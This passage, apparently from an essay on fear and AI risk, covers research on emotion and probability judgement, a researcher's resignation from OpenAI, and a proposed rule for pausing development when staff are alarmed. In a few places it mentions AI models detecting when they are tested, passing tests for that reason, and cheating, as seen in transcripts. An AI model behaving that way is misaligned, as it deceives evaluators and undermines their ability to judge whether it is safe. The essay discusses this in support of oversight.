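Lerner and three colleagues tested the idea on a national scale in November 2001, two months after the attacks on New York and Washington. They randomly assigned 973 Americans, aged 13 to 88, to news stories and writing tasks that aroused different emotions about the attacks. Fear raised people's estimates of the risk of terrorism and made them plan more precautions, while anger did the opposite. On average, people put their own chance of being hurt in a terrorist attack within a year at about one in five. At that rate, terrorists would have hurt nearly 60 million Americans. Anger made the estimates more accurate only because they were far too high to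 begin with.

Fear may also make people less sensitive to how likely a danger is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked students how much they would pay to avoid either losing $20 or receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The amount people would pay to avoid the shock rose by less than half when its probability rose 99-fold. In another experiment by the same researchers, 70% of students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but 65% preferred the kiss when each had a 1% chance.

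These results are weaker than their fame suggests. Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated 28 psychology experiments, tried the kiss experiment on about 7,000 people in 2018 and did not find the effect. Peter McGraw and colleagues (2010) explained such results differently, proposing that people find it hard to multiply a probability by anything without a price, whether or not it frightens them. Either explanation should worry AI developers, since extinction is frightening and has no price. Someone who imagines extinction vividly may feel much the same about a 0.1% risk as about a 10% risk.

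### Are experts any different?

Most of these participants were students or members of the public with no special knowledge, and the emotions the researchers aroused probably soon passed. Engineers have logs and test results and can take weeks to think, so fear may not distort their estimates as much.

Fear can still affect how professionals handle risk. In 2015 Alain Cohn and colleagues reported an experiment with 162 financial professionals. Those reminded of a stock market crash were more fearful than those reminded of a boom, and they put less money into a risky investment, even when they knew its exact odds. At least one later replication attempt with students found no such effect, so the size of the problem is unclear.

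Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists who had long disagreed about intuition, concluded in 2009 that experts' hunches deserve trust when the work has regular patterns and the experts have learned from prompt feedback on their mistakes. AI engineers get such feedback on some questions. An engineer who suspects from a transcript that a model is cheating can investigate, and she often learns the same day whether she was right. After hundreds of such cases, her unease about a transcript deserves considerable trust. But nobody has had any feedback on whether AI will kill everyone, so the same engineer can be close to a layperson on that question, and her feeling that the risk is 10% rather than 2% deserves much less trust.

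### Three philosophies of fear

In *The Anxious Mind* (2018), the philosopher Charlie Kurth argues that one kind of anxiety, which he calls practical anxiety, is a useful response to uncertainty about what to do because it makes people stop, gather information and reconsider. Teller's worry about the atmosphere led to this kind of inquiry. Experimental work by the political scientist Michael MacKuen and colleagues (2010) gives Kurth's view some support. People made anxious by a political news story looked for more information, including from the other side, while angry people mostly sought out views they already held.

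Kurth accepts that anxiety doesn't always work this well. Some people avoid whatever worries them, and others settle for the first reassuring answer. An anxious team with a launch date might run one more test and feel much better when the model passes, although it may have passed only because it detected the test. If so, the team's relief would do more damage than its anxiety, because it could lead the team to release a dangerous model.

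Sabine Roeser, a Dutch philosopher who studies the ethics of technology, goes further and argues that emotions are a way of perceiving moral features of a risk, such as unfairness or the lack of consent, which a calculation of expected deaths leaves out. She wants engineers to use their own emotions when they design things. Coxon's complaint that entering the race is a gamble "that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" illustrates her argument about moral features. He is objecting to who decides, so a lower probability of disaster would not fully answer him.

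Sunstein, whose objection to the precautionary principle came up earlier, argued in a 2002 article that people feeling strong emotions focus on the worst outcome and pay little attention to how unlikely it is. He called this probability neglect. In his small experiment, law students who had read a frightening description of cancer would pay far less than ten times as much to remove a risk ten times as large. The mistake can be deadly. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove long distances instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more of them died on the roads over the next year as a result.

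Sunstein is the better guide to the size of a risk, because fear is not a reliable perception of danger. People feel safest in their cars, for example, despite the danger of driving. Roeser's claim is more convincing about fairness, but feelings about fairness can conflict. An engineer may feel indignant that nobody asked the public, while a cancer patient feels indignant that anyone would hold up a cure. Both have noticed something that matters, and it takes argument to decide between them. The earlier discussion of consent provides some of that argument, and it does not depend on fear.

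### Fears that favour speed

Developers also have fears that make them hurry. According to Marks, companies carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. To Coxon, some of this fear seemed unreasonable. He said it "sometimes feels like there's maybe excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China".

Fear of a rival is evidence about the race only if it depends on what the rival is doing. If staff would be just as afraid of a rival two years behind as of one two months behind, their fear is not evidence about the race. Rotblat's colleagues at Los Alamos kept working after the German project had ended, which suggests that fear of a German bomb had motivated them less than they supposed. Fear makes people prefer the option that feels safe, and going faster may feel safe to a developer who is thinking about China,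 so the experiments on fear don't predict that a frightened developer will slow down.

The fear of wasting work has even less to do with danger. In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an aircraft company that was developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a competitor began selling a better plane. 85% said they would spend the last million dollars of the research budget on finishing. When the question left out the money already spent, only 17% wanted to put a million dollars into such a plane. An AI company that has paid for most of a training run may be tempted to continue for the same reason. The money is gone whether it stops or continues. A six-week delay does put the company's lead at risk, but the company can resume training the same model afterward.

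People who fear that patients will die during a delay have a stronger point, because those deaths are certain to happen and the AI might have prevented some of them. But demographers have already counted those deaths, so counting the fear separately would be double counting again. The fear can also make people overlook how unlikely the benefit is. The earlier figure of 7.1 million lives for a six-week delay assumes that the system would end ordinary mortality at once. If there is only a 1% chance of that, the expected loss is 71,000 lives. Someone whose mother is dying will find it hard to keep the 1% in mind, just as someone who lies awake thinking about extinction will find it hard to keep the probability of extinction in mind.

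Managers who dismiss their engineers' alarm as emotional should ask whether their own fear of falling behind would survive the same questions.

### Does resigning help anyone else?

Coxon said that he first decided to leave because "I can't be part of this anymore", and only then concluded that resigning could be useful. His first reason was about his own conduct rather than the effects of resigning. Someone who thinks a project is wrong may refuse to work on it even if a replacement starts the next day, as Bernard Williams thought George could refuse to make weapons. Such a refusal keeps them from taking part in something they think is wrong, but it doesn't make anyone safer.

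It is hard to establish whether Coxon's resignation made anyone safer. It reached an enormous audience, and Senator Bernie Sanders took up his concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development. Within days, Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, mainly because of growing worries about safety. Globes' *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* (2026) leaves open whether Coxon caused this or OpenAI had planned to wait anyway. Amodei published his first essay on pacing four days after the resignation, but gave other reasons for it. In November, Coxon told an audience at Stanford, "I'm not sure I made the right decision in leaving", and wondered whether he could have done more by staying to work on safety, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*.

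Giving up something valuable makes a warning more believable, and Coxon left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares. But he still had shares in OpenAI, and he told the same audience he was keeping them because he liked money. A few days later he promised to give their value to AI safety organisations. The episode was embarrassing, but it has no bearing on whether he is right about AI. If anything, owning OpenAI shares gave him a reason to keep quiet.

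Resignations can weaken opposition inside a company in a way that the person leaving may not see. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman observed that when an organisation gets worse, the people who care most about it, who are also the most likely to complain, are often the first to leave. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees would object to a reckless training run. If half of them resign and the company replaces them with people who don't mind, the share who would object falls from 30% to 15%. The loss is greater if those who leave worked on safety than if, like Coxon, they were making the models more capable.

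Coxon also claimed that the companies only "give lip service to slowing down" to keep staff from leaving en masse. This may be too cynical, but if it is even partly true, employees have considerable power until they leave. A hundred researchers who said they would resign if Anthropic restarted pretraining in January without an outside review might achieve more than a hundred who resigned in December. Rotblat could not make this kind of threat because he had to keep his reasons secret, whereas Coxon was free to but made his case to his colleagues in public only after he had left.

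### A rule for worried developers

When people who have worked with a model become alarmed about it, the company should postpone the next step that would be hard to undo and have someone outside the team investigate. The delay should be short and have a set end date. Meanwhile, each worried person should write down what they saw, what they fear it could lead to and what finding would reassure them. The investigator needs access to the records and should count separate observations, not the people who repeat them.

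Even a fairly modest alarm can justify a two-week hold. By the same rough count that gave 7.1 million lives for six weeks, two weeks comes to about 2.4 million, or 0.03% of the world's population. The hold therefore needs to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.03 percentage points. Suppose that 1 serious defect in 200 would lead to extinction, and that two weeks of checking would find and fix half of all such defects. If the chance of a defect is 10%, the check lowers the risk by 0.025 points, which is slightly too little. If an informative alarm has raised that chance to 25%, the check lowers the risk by about 0.06 points, which is twice what is needed. An alarm that would have occurred with or without a defect leaves the reduction at 0.025 points.

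Staff must be able to report their worries without risking their jobs. Tom's Hardware mentions a former OpenAI safety employee who wants the industry to learn from experts in aviation and nuclear engineering. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. If AI companies had a similar system, fewer employees would have to choose between staying silent and talking to a reporter.

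If the same worry could justify only one hold, and a second required new evidence, this rule would not let a nervous employee hold up a project forever. People who fear delay should follow the rule too. An executive who believes that a rival is about to launch something dangerous should write down why, and someone else should check those reasons before the company cuts its safety work short.

Anxiety can't settle how large the risk is, how long a full delay should last, or whether training should stop for good, as some of the people in the Axios report wanted. Those questions need the evidence and arguments about risk, consent and rivals that the earlier cases provide. Fading anxiety doesn't show that a model is safe either, because people get used to things. Coxon said that models' ability to detect when someone is testing them, once science fiction, was now "just a daily fact of working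 with these AIs". The company should decide whether to resume based on what the investigation found, not on whether everyone has calmed down. If the investigator finds nothing and the staff are still afraid, their fear alone is no reason to wait longer, but the company must still show the people at risk why it thinks the next step is safe.
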